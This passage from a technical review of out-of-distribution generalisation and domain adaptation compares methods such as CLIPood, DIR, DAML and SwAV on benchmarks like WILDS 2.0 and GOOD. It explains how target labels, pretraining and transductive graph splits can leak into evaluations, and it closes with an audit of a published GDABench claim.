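| ERM | DeiT-S (a small vision transformer) | 61.9 |

SAGM looks for *flat* solutions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. It gained two points over ERM, and using a different network with ERM also gained two points.

Other recent results are similar. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) reports 53.7% on TerraIncognita, compared with 47.8% for ERM and 52.9% for the best earlier method. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), a new causal method beat the alternatives by 2.1 to 4.2 points on three datasets when the pretrained features stayed fixed. When the whole network was fine-tuned and photographs were the target, the method scored 95.0%, compared with 95.1% for ERM and 95.2% for IRM. The paper suggests that the pretrained network was already near its limit on photographs.

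The evidence is less clear for models that combine video, sound or other signals. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks and concluded that specialised methods offer only marginal gains over ERM. Some of their results show larger gains. In diagnosing motor faults from vibration and sound, the best method scored 78.2% and ERM 69.9%. But no method did well on every task. MBCD came first at recognising kitchen actions from video and sound, with 64.9% against ERM's 59.8%, but last at fault diagnosis. A model trained on target data scored 99.9% at fault diagnosis, so methods that don't use target data still have plenty of room for improvement there.

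The largest gains come from methods that preserve broad pretraining. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, started every method from the same CLIP-type model. They measured how closely that model's representation of each target image matched its representation of the correct class name, before any training on the source, and split the images at a fixed score. Average accuracies over five datasets, in per cent, were:

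| Method | All images | Good match | Poor match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 65.5 | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CORAL | 65.0 | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| Pretrained model, no source training | 71.5 | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| Averaged weights | 73.6 | 79.8 | 53.0 |
| CLIPood | 78.1 | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Model also trained on the target | 86.8 | 91.0 | 75.8 |

CLIPood keeps the weights and outputs close to those of the pretrained model. It beats empirical risk minimisation (ERM) by more than 12 points, while ordinary fine-tuning does worse than the pretrained model with no source training. All the methods perform much worse on images that pretraining had not already connected with the right name. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit pretrained features and learn few new ones that generalise.

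### Finding the part of a graph that decides the label

In graph classification, the invariant feature may be a *subgraph*. A molecule's toxicity might depend on one group of atoms, while the rest of the molecule is background that varies between collections. If most toxic molecules in the source share a background, ERM may learn the background instead.

DIR, short for "discovering invariant rationales", tries to separate the two:

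1. A network scores every edge and keeps a fixed share of the highest-scoring ones as the candidate subgraph. The remaining edges form the background.
2. The method pairs each candidate with backgrounds from other graphs in the batch, combining their representations without building new molecules.
3. It trains the model to predict the candidate's original label in every pairing, with a low average loss and a low *variance* of the loss across backgrounds.

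Changing the background should affect the loss little if the candidate contains the toxic group, and more if it contains only the usual background.

CIGA, another method from 2022, looks for subgraphs that predict the label and resemble each other when their graphs have the same label. It does this without swapping backgrounds. In toxicity prediction, for example, a contrastive loss pulls together the representations of subgraphs from two toxic molecules and pushes apart those from a toxic and a harmless one. The basic version assumes a known size for the subgraph that determines the label. A second version drops this assumption by also training the model to predict the label from the rest of the graph, though less well than from the chosen subgraph.

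Both methods assume that a separable subgraph decides the label. This is plausible for toxicity caused by one chemical group, but less so for a property such as solubility, which depends on the whole molecule. If a background always occurs with the deciding group, neither method can use the source labels to tell the two apart.

### GOOD: the same feature, two kinds of shift

Gui, Li and colleagues (2022), in *GOOD*, built a benchmark that shifts the same feature in two ways. It contains 11 graph datasets and compares ERM with nine other methods. In the molecule data, for example, the shifting feature may be the number of atoms:

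- In a *covariate* split, training and test molecules have different sizes. The developers sort the molecules by size and divide the list.
- In a *concept* split, size is strongly correlated with the label in training, but the correlation is different in the test set. The developers select molecules to create this pattern.

GOOD's concept splits change the relation between the label and an irrelevant feature, as with the coloured digits. They are not full concept shifts, because the labelling rule stays the same. The benchmark assumes that some invariant part of the graph fully determines the label, so a model that found this part could use the same rule throughout.

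Each row of the table compares one specialised method with ERM. Scores for the HIV molecules are AUROC × 100, and all other scores are accuracies or similar measures in per cent.

| Data and shifting feature | Method | Covariate: ERM | Covariate: method | Concept: ERM | Concept: method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV molecules, size | DIR | 59.9 | 57.1 | 63.3 | 72.6 |
| HIV molecules, scaffold | DIR | 69.6 | 67.5 | 72.3 | 69.1 |
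| Sentences, length | IRM | 81.3 | 79.9 | 72.4 | 77.5 |
| Twitch users, language | Mixup | 49.0 | 52.3 | 57.3 | 55.3 |
| arXiv papers, year | Mixup | 71.1 | 71.3 | 67.3 | 64.8 |

On HIV molecules split by size, DIR beats ERM by more than nine points under the concept split but loses to it by almost three under the covariate split. This makes sense because DIR swaps backgrounds, which breaks a correlation between background and label but does not create molecules of a new size. Mixup has the opposite pattern on Twitch.

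Even in concept splits, DIR does not always beat ERM. It scored below ERM when the shifting feature was the scaffold, the molecule's structural core. It also scored lower on the artificial dataset GOOD-Motif, with 72.1% against ERM's 81.4% in the concept split where the base graph was the shifting feature. GOOD-Motif should suit DIR well, because a small attached shape alone determines the label, and it is modelled on a dataset from the DIR paper. In predicting solubility, DIR's error was about three times ERM's.

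Across the benchmark, most methods scored close to ERM. Group-robust training came first most often, on 8 of 34 shifted splits, followed by VREx on 7. These results are from 2022, so current graph methods may compare differently. But they show that an average over both kinds of shift can hide a useful method, and that success on one kind is weak evidence of success on the other.

### Rejecting a new class by confidence or distance

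None of these methods prepares a model for a target with new classes. If an already trained ACM classifier receives robotics papers, it can at most flag them, using a score for how unfamiliar each paper is.

The simplest score is the highest class probability, but probabilities depend only on the differences between the network's raw scores for the classes. A paper with raw scores of 6, 2, 2, 2 and 2 gets a probability of 93% for the first topic. A second paper with scores of 2, −2, −2, −2 and −2 gets the same probability, although it matches every topic less well. *Energy-based* detection uses the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated raw scores. The result is 6.1 for the first paper and 2.1 for the second, so a cut-off of 4 would reject only the second.

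Distance-based detection compares a paper's features with those of the training papers. Suppose database papers centre on 0 along some line and networking papers on 10. A paper at −50 lies far on the "databases" side of the boundary, so a linear classifier will give that label a probability close to 1. But the paper is 50 units from the nearest class centre, so a distance rule would reject it. Practical versions allow for the spread of each feature, or measure the distance to the nearest training examples. They fail if the network maps robotics papers close to computer-vision papers, which can happen because it was never trained to separate them.

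Without target data, the cut-off for all these scores has to be set on source data. A common choice is the value that 95% of held-out source papers pass. This limits false alarms to 5% on the source, but the rate on the target can be higher. Suppose robotics papers make up 3% of the target and the detector flags 80% of them, but it also flags 30% of the other papers because their vocabulary is unfamiliar. The detector then flags 31.5% of all target papers, and only about 8% of the flagged papers are about robotics.

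A method that improves generalisation does not always improve OOD detection. Dong and colleagues also tested methods on OOD detection and on detecting likely mistakes, and found that some raised the model's accuracy but made it less trustworthy.

### Open-world graph learning

On a graph, a paper's neighbours can help show whether it belongs to a new class. Suppose a detector scores unfamiliarity from 0 to 1 and flags papers above 0.5. A robotics paper full of computer-vision terms scores only 0.4, but the papers linked to it score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Averaging the paper's own score with its neighbours' mean of 0.8 gives 0.6, so the detector flags it. This works only if new-class papers link mainly to each other. The first robotics papers in an archive will mostly cite papers on old topics, so averaging could hide them when detection would be most useful.

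The neighbours' scores are available only at prediction time, and the model can stay fixed. Many methods called open-world graph learning need target data during training. OpenWGL, for instance, trains on a graph that already contains the unlabelled papers from new classes, so it belongs with the open-set methods. Someone who needs a model before those papers exist cannot use it in that form.

### Open domain generalisation

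When there are several source domains, they may not share the same classes. *Open Domain Generalization with Domain-Augmented Meta-Learning* (Shu, Cao and colleagues, 2021) defines a setting in which each source can have its own label set and the unseen target can contain classes that no source has. The model must recognise any class that appears in at least one source and mark everything else "unknown".

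Matching features among the sources would mix their classes, for instance one source's dogs with another's houses and guitars. A class that appears in one source also gives the model little idea of how it might look elsewhere. Shu and colleagues' method, DAML, therefore trains a separate network for each source and shares information between them in three ways:

1. **Mixing examples.** It blends the features and labels of examples from all the sources, with random weights. A blend of 60% dog, 30% house and 10% guitar gives the first network some experience of classes its own source lacks.
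2. **Sharing predictions.** Each network also learns from the class probabilities that the other networks assign to its images.
3. **Rehearsing the shift.** For each source, the method takes a trial training step and measures how well the updated network does on the *other* sources. It then adjusts the original weights to reduce both losses, which favours updates that also help elsewhere.

At prediction time, DAML averages the outputs of all the networks and rejects inputs when the averaged prediction has low confidence. Shu and colleagues report higher accuracy than earlier generalisation methods on both known and new classes. But training simulates only shifts between the available sources, and the blended examples contain only known classes, so neither gives the model examples of new classes.

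### Why a rejected class has no name

Even a perfect detector, which would set aside every paper on a new topic, couldn't name the topic. It might be robotics or graphics, but nothing in the ACM labels connects either name with those papers. If the archive's owners swapped the two names, the source data and the trained model would be the same, so the model can't be used to tell which name is right. Clustering could divide the rejected papers into groups, but a person would still have to read some papers from each group to name it.

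A class description supplies the missing connection. CLIP can match photographs to such descriptions, and a language model could compare each paper's title with a short description of robotics. Someone still has to provide the candidate names or descriptions, which require no target examples but are information about the target's label set.

When Teterwak and colleagues tested a pretrained model without source training, it was right only 4.5% of the time on the poorly matched images from TerraIncognita. Class names alone are therefore of little use if pretraining has not connected them with images of that kind.

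## How to test a method without breaking the setting's rules

An adapted model may beat ERM because it uses unlabelled target data well, because it was trained with stronger augmentation, or because somebody tuned it on target labels that the setting doesn't allow. A fair test has to distinguish between these explanations.

### What unlabelled target data adds

*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) introduces WILDS 2.0, which was designed to measure the value of unlabelled data. It keeps the labelled examples in eight datasets from an earlier benchmark unchanged and adds 14.5 million unlabelled ones. Labelled data from source domains is for training, from validation domains for choosing settings, and from target domains only for the final test. The unlabelled examples can come from any of these domains, or from *extra* domains that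 have no labels, but no unlabelled target example is also a test example. ERM and an adaptation method therefore have the same labels and the same test, and differ in whether they use the unlabelled data.

The table gives scores on the target domains. Noisy Student trains a model fully before using its pseudo-labels to train the next one. SwAV is a form of contrastive pretraining. In the last column, ERM trains with the true labels of the "unlabelled" examples.

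| Dataset and measure | Unlabelled data from | ERM | DANN | Noisy Student | SwAV | ERM, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 tissue scans, accuracy | Target | 82.0 | 68.4 | 86.7 | 91.4 | – |
| FMoW satellite images, accuracy in worst region | Target | 34.8 | 34.6 | 37.8 | 36.3 | 58.7 |
| iWildCam animal photographs, Macro-F1 | Extra | 32.2 | 31.9 | 32.1 | 29.0 | 44.0 |
| Molecules, average precision | Target | 28.3 | 20.4 | 27.5 | – | – |
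| Amazon reviews, accuracy for 10th-percentile user | Target | 54.2 | 53.3 | – | – | 56.4 |

Unlabelled target data clearly helped on the tissue scans and satellite images. But every adaptation method scored below ERM on the molecules, on estimating wealth from satellite images, and on finding heads of wheat in photographs. Coding errors are unlikely to explain this, because the same implementations, apart from CORAL, beat ERM on a standard shift from photographs to sketches.

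The last column shows how much room there was for improvement. On the satellite images, true labels added 23.9 points, and the best adaptation method gained 3.0, about an eighth of that. On the Amazon reviews, true labels added only 2.2 points, so the failure of adaptation there is weak evidence against the methods.

Results can also vary a lot between training runs. ERM's accuracy on Camelyon17 had a standard deviation of 7.4 points across runs, compared with 2.0 for SwAV. If ERM and Noisy Student had each been run only once, Noisy Student could easily have scored below ERM.

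On Camelyon17, SwAV improved on ERM by 9.4 points, the same gain that Lee and colleagues got by tuning the first layer on target labels. This suggests that unlabelled images can help a lot on this dataset, but it doesn't show that they are as good as labels, because the two studies started from different models.

### Augmentation and extra domains

ERM scored 70.8% on Camelyon17 without augmentation, 11.2 points lower than with it. Someone who compared SwAV with this weaker baseline would report a gain of 20.6 points, more than half of it from augmentation. Sagawa and colleagues avoid this by giving every method the same augmentation on each dataset.

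The augmentation includes random colour changes that imitate differences in how hospitals stain tissue samples. These changes supply some of the knowledge that a method might otherwise have to learn from target images. This is legitimate in any setting if the developer chose the colour changes from general knowledge of microscopy, but it is a leak if they chose them after looking at the target scans.

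Extra domains can also help test whether unlabelled data improves a model because it comes from the target or simply because there is more of it. Training the same method separately on equal amounts of unlabelled source, extra and target data would distinguish these explanations. Sagawa and colleagues used only one of these types per dataset, so their scores can't do so. A model whose unlabelled data comes only from extra domains has had no access to target data, so its result belongs with OOD generalisation.

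The animal photographs show that extra domains can contain information that current methods fail to extract. The unlabelled set had 819,120 images from 3,215 extra cameras, but no method improved on ERM by using them. When ERM was trained with labels for those images, it gained 11.8 points.

### Can methods from different settings be compared?

Comparing methods from different settings is a poor way to rank algorithms, because one method has more information than the other. If a method that used 600,000 images from the target hospital beats one that used none, the result doesn't show which algorithm is better.

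A hospital deciding whether to collect unlabelled scans needs to compare methods across settings, such as ERM, which doesn't use them, and SwAV, which does. The difference between their scores estimates how much the scans help someone using SwAV. The comparison can also reveal a weak algorithm when the method with less information scores higher. DANN used the extra images and still scored 13.6 points below ERM.

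Sagawa and colleagues ask researchers to report all results on one WILDS benchmark and to note any unlabelled data they used. This seems better than separate rankings, as long as researchers also note how they did tuning and pretraining.

### Tuning on target labels

Using an adaptation method requires choosing its settings, such as the learning rate and the weight of the alignment loss, and which *checkpoint*, or saved version of the model, to keep. In *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022) observe that most papers on unsupervised adaptation make these choices with target labels. This is called *oracle* selection, and it breaks the rules of the setting.

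DomainBed, the benchmark by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, compares three selection rules:

- *Training-domain validation* sets aside some examples from every source domain and picks the model that does best on them.
- *Leave-one-domain-out validation* trains on all the source domains but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each domain. The settings with the best average are then used to train on all the sources.
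- *Test-domain validation* is oracle selection.

How hyperparameters are chosen can change which method looks better. On the coloured digits, IRM and ERM tied when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose hyperparameters using source data, but IRM won clearly when they used target labels. Validating on a held-out source domain resembles testing on an unseen domain more closely than validating on the training domains does, but it leaves less data for training. With only ACM and Citation as sources, each trial model would train on just one network.

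Another option is a labelled validation domain that is neither source nor target, as in WILDS. GOOD, the graph benchmark by Gui and colleagues, shows how much this can matter. For the HIV molecules in the concept split by size, the AUROC scores × 100 were:

| Validation molecules | ERM | DIR | DIR's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as training | 44.8 | 68.3 | 23.6 |
| Shifted | 63.3 | 72.6 | 9.4 |

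Changing the validation set improved ERM by 18.5 points, about twice DIR's lead under the better validation rule. A shifted validation set helped ERM on most splits, but not all.

Such a set also gives information about the target. In the concept split of GOOD's coloured digits, colour predicts the label strongly in the training set, weakly in the validation set and not at all in the test set. Choosing the model that does best on the validation set therefore favours models that rely less on colour. A developer without such a set should expect lower scores than those reported on the benchmark.

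### Choosing a model without target labels

A *validator* is a score that stands in for target accuracy when choosing a model. Musgrave and colleagues describe several that need no target labels:

| Validator | What gives a good score | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | Correct answers on held-out source examples | The target is too different |
| Entropy | Confident target predictions | The model is confident and wrong |
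| Deep embedded validation | Low loss on source examples that resemble the target | Its correction for noisy weights becomes extreme |
| Soft neighbourhood density | Target features with many close neighbours | All the features form one cluster |
| ClassAMI | Predicted classes that match clusters in the features | The clusters are right but have the wrong names |

ClassAMI measures whether a model gives inputs in the same cluster the same label, whatever that label is. Like feature matching, it can't detect that a model has swapped two classes.

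Musgrave and colleagues tested validators on a million checkpoints from ten adaptation methods and 31 tasks. Leaving out the digit task, and using the validator that suited each method best, average accuracy was between 1.7 and 6.3 points lower than with oracle selection. The differences were larger still for some methods on DomainNet126, which contains photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art. These are averages over its 12 tasks, in per cent:

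| Method | Oracle selection | Label-free selection |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 50.3 | 50.3 |
| DANN | 57.2 | 50.3 |
| MCC | 61.6 | 60.9 |

MCC trains the model not to confuse classes on target inputs. When validators selected the models, MCC kept nearly all of its gain, while DANN lost its seven-point gain. DANN's validator was source accuracy, which was highest for the unadapted model, so almost every model selected for DANN was one that DANN had not yet changed.

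*Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (Ericsson, Li and Hospedales, 2023) tested 15 validators and included source-free and test-time adaptation. The table averages over adaptation methods. Each row shows the validator with the highest average accuracy and, in the last column, the highest rank correlation with target accuracy that any validator reached (1 is a perfect ranking).

| Setting and data | No adaptation | Best validator | Oracle | Highest correlation |
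|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised, 21 image tasks | 63.5 | 66.3 | 69.9 | 0.65 |
| Source-free, Office-Home | 56.5 | 61.3 | 64.9 | 0.11 |
| Test-time, CIFAR-10-C | 70.6 | 81.2 | 85.5 | 0.14 |
| Test-time, Office-Home | 57.0 | 37.4 | 58.7 | 0.29 |

Validators are fairly useful when the source data is available, and much less reliable without it. In the last row, using the best validator gave results almost 20 points worse than not adapting. One source-free method fell to 1.6% accuracy with a poor validator. The unadapted model was among the candidates in both cases.

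Even these figures are optimistic, because finding the best of 15 validators requires target labels, and a practitioner has to choose one in advance. Cluster-based scores such as ClassAMI are a reasonable choice for ordinary unsupervised adaptation. Ericsson and colleagues also found that the best validators worked better on target inputs that the model had not adapted to, so setting some aside for validation is worthwhile.

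Choosing a method that is easy to tune also helps. In the same tests, 43% of MCC's checkpoints beat the unadapted baseline, compared with 25% of DANN's.

Signs of oracle selection often appear in a paper's methods section. They include a score taken from the epoch that performed best on the target, a search over settings with no stated selection rule, and a target dataset with no validation split. To avoid oracle selection, researchers can choose a selection rule that uses no target labels before the test and apply it to every method. Oracle scores are still useful as an upper limit if they appear in a separate column and the baseline is also given an oracle score. In Ericsson and colleagues' main test, oracle selection raised even the unadapted model's score from 63.5% to 65.6%.

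If a developer really does have target labels for tuning, the fair rivals are semi-supervised methods, which can train on some of those labels.

### Pretraining that includes the "unseen" domain

A model pretrained on web images may have seen thousands of sketches before someone tests it on the "unseen" domain of sketches. The target domain is then not new to the model, even if the labelled source data follows every rule of the setting.

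Even ordinary ImageNet pretraining can expose a model to the target domain when the target is photographs, since ImageNet consists mostly of them. In Musgrave and colleagues' results on Office-Home, unadapted models that started from ImageNet weights averaged 74.5% when the target was photographs and 42.9% when it was clip art. Exposure may not explain the whole difference, because clip art may be harder to recognise.

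The direct way to measure exposure is to remove the target domain from the pretraining data, replace it with the same number of other images, pretrain again and compare the scores. This takes a lot of compute for a large model, and is impossible without access to its training data. An easier check is to test the pretrained model on the target before any source training. A high score suggests that the pretraining data included the domain, though the model might instead have learned features that transfer well.

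Prior knowledge of the particular images probably doesn't explain most of CLIPood's advantage, though the evidence, from Teterwak and colleagues, is indirect. On images that pretraining had not already connected with the right class name, the pretrained model lost most of its lead over ERM, but CLIPood kept most of its own.

Starting every method from the same pretrained weights makes comparisons fairer but doesn't remove the leak of target data into pretraining. A method that preserves pretrained features will benefit more from that leak than one that overwrites them. Claims about new domains are better tested on target data that appeared after pretraining ended or was never public.

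Earlier exposure to similar data can also make adaptation look less useful than it is. In WILDS 2.0, further language-model training on unlabelled comments and reviews did not improve the results. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that the model's original training text may already have resembled these comments and reviews, leaving little more to learn from them.

Text-based graphs have a similar problem. In GDABench's experiment with arXiv papers, the language model that enriched the text may have had the test papers in its training data, so some of A2GNN's gain may come from memorisation.

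### Test nodes that are visible during training

Many graph benchmarks divide the nodes of a single graph into training and test nodes. Even when the test labels are hidden, the model can use the test nodes' features during training. Suppose the nodes are papers, and a 2019 test paper cites a 2010 training paper. If the program treats citations as two-way links, message passing adds the 2019 paper's title words to the 2010 paper's representation. The training loss uses only the 2010 paper's label, but the model has still learned from an input that was supposed to be unavailable.

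Training is transductive if it includes the test inputs and inductive if it leaves them out. Both are legitimate, but a transductive experiment can't support a claim about OOD generalisation. It should be grouped with the adaptation methods, even if the method doesn't deliberately use the target inputs.

GOOD creates its node-level concept splits by masking nodes in one graph instead of building separate graphs. In its arXiv covariate split by year, the shifted test set contains 48,603 of the 169,343 papers, or 29%. To keep the experiment inductive, the training program must also remove those papers and their edges from message passing. If it doesn't, the ranking of methods may still be informative, since every method has the same advantage, but the measured loss of accuracy under shift may be too small.

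Other studies divide graphs differently:

- *Random-Set Graph Neural Networks* (2026) is openly transductive. It masks the labels of some classes and leaves their nodes in the training graph. Although the paper calls its task OOD detection, the access to data matches open-set adaptation.
- *Rethinking Graph Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) splits its cross-domain datasets by subgraph, so that nodes from separate domains go into training and testing.
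- *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Graph Embedding* (2020) trains on a sampled subgraph and tests on the rest of the graph, which the model did not see.

Separate networks such as ACM and DBLP avoid this problem because message passing can't carry information between them. Merging their word lists still leaks some information about the target, though less, so the list for an OOD generalisation test should contain only words from the source networks.

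In edge prediction, an edge can be both an input and the answer. If the task is to predict whether one paper cites another, a model that passes messages along that citation already has the answer in its input. *Same Graph Cross-Task Transfer in GNNs* (2026) therefore removes the validation and test edges from message passing. It also gives every method the same unlinked pairs as negative examples, because drawing new pairs for each method would change the task.

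You can find most of these leaks by replacing the features of all the target nodes with random numbers, rewiring the edges that touch them, and training again with the same random seed. If the method uses only source data, the trained weights will be identical to the original ones, up to rounding error. Any larger difference means that target information has entered the training.

Removing the target nodes also makes the source graph sparser, which may lower the score for reasons unrelated to the leak. Deleting a similar number of random source nodes in another run gives a rough estimate of that effect.

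### What each setting permits

The table lists what a method may use at each stage. Partial, open-set and universal versions follow the same rules, except that a universal method may not use a list of the target's classes or the true share of unknown inputs.

| Setting | Training | Tuning | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-supervised adaptation | Source labels, target inputs and a stated number of target labels | Part of the same stated number of target labels | Other target labels, from a random sample |
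| Unsupervised adaptation | Source labels and unlabelled target inputs | Source labels, other labelled domains, or a label-free validator | Target labels, after all choices are final |
| Source-free adaptation | A source-trained model, then stored target inputs | Settings fixed on other domains, or a label-free validator on the target | Target labels, after all choices are final |
| Test-time adaptation | A source-trained model, then target inputs in order of arrival | Settings fixed before the stream starts | The prediction made for each input at the time |
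| OOD generalisation | Source domains, and extra domains if stated | Held-out source examples or domains, or a stated validation domain | A fixed model on a target absent from training |
| OOD detection without target data | Source data only | A cut-off from held-out source examples | Known and new classes, with both error rates |

Testing a model on the inputs it adapted to is acceptable if those are the only inputs that need labels. For example, someone who wants to label one complete archive of papers can adapt to all of it. Claiming that the model also works on papers that arrive later requires a separate target test set, as in WILDS 2.0.

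None of these settings has an agreed rule about pretraining, so any report of results should have a separate entry that names the pretrained model and states whether its training data could have included data from the target domain.

### An audit of one published claim

Liu and colleagues conclude from GDABench that simple GNN variants can outperform specialised methods for graph adaptation. For example, with US airports as the source and European airports as the target, SimGDA+ scores 57.5%, while A2GNN, the best specialised method on this task, scores 53.5%.

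All methods train on every source node and every target node without using the target labels, which is allowed in unsupervised adaptation. The model adapts to the same 399 airports it is tested on, so the result applies only to labelling those airports.

The airport data has no text or images, and its node features encode only each airport's degree, so exposure to the target data through a pretrained model is not a concern.

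The benchmark's description mentions a grid search for every method, but not the score used to select the best configuration. SimGDA+ is a family of 42 combinations, but only one score is reported per task. The paper says that it uses the "optimal" number of neighbour steps and type of aggregation. Unless these were chosen by a label-free rule, they were chosen using target labels, and the comparison breaks the setting's rules.

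Picking the best of 42 equally good models would inflate the score by about 2.2 standard deviations. The reported standard deviation between runs is 0.38 points, or about 0.22 for an average of three runs, so chance variation between runs would add only about half a point. A larger concern is that selecting with target labels may have picked out a design that suits airports. The best number of neighbour steps varies between networks, and a practitioner without labels wouldn't know it in advance.

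The four-point lead amounts to 16 of the 399 airports. With a test set of that size, each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so this task alone is weak evidence. SimGDA+'s lead across all six airport tasks is more convincing, although those tasks reuse the same three networks.

The evidence shows only that, on most of the airport tasks, at least one combination of standard components beats every specialised method in the benchmark. To show that a practitioner could benefit, the researchers could choose one combination on the blog networks and test it unchanged on the airports. They could also use ClassAMI to choose among the 42 combinations and among the settings of every specialised method. Publishing the median score of the 42 combinations would be a useful first step, and would need no new training if the original scores still exist.
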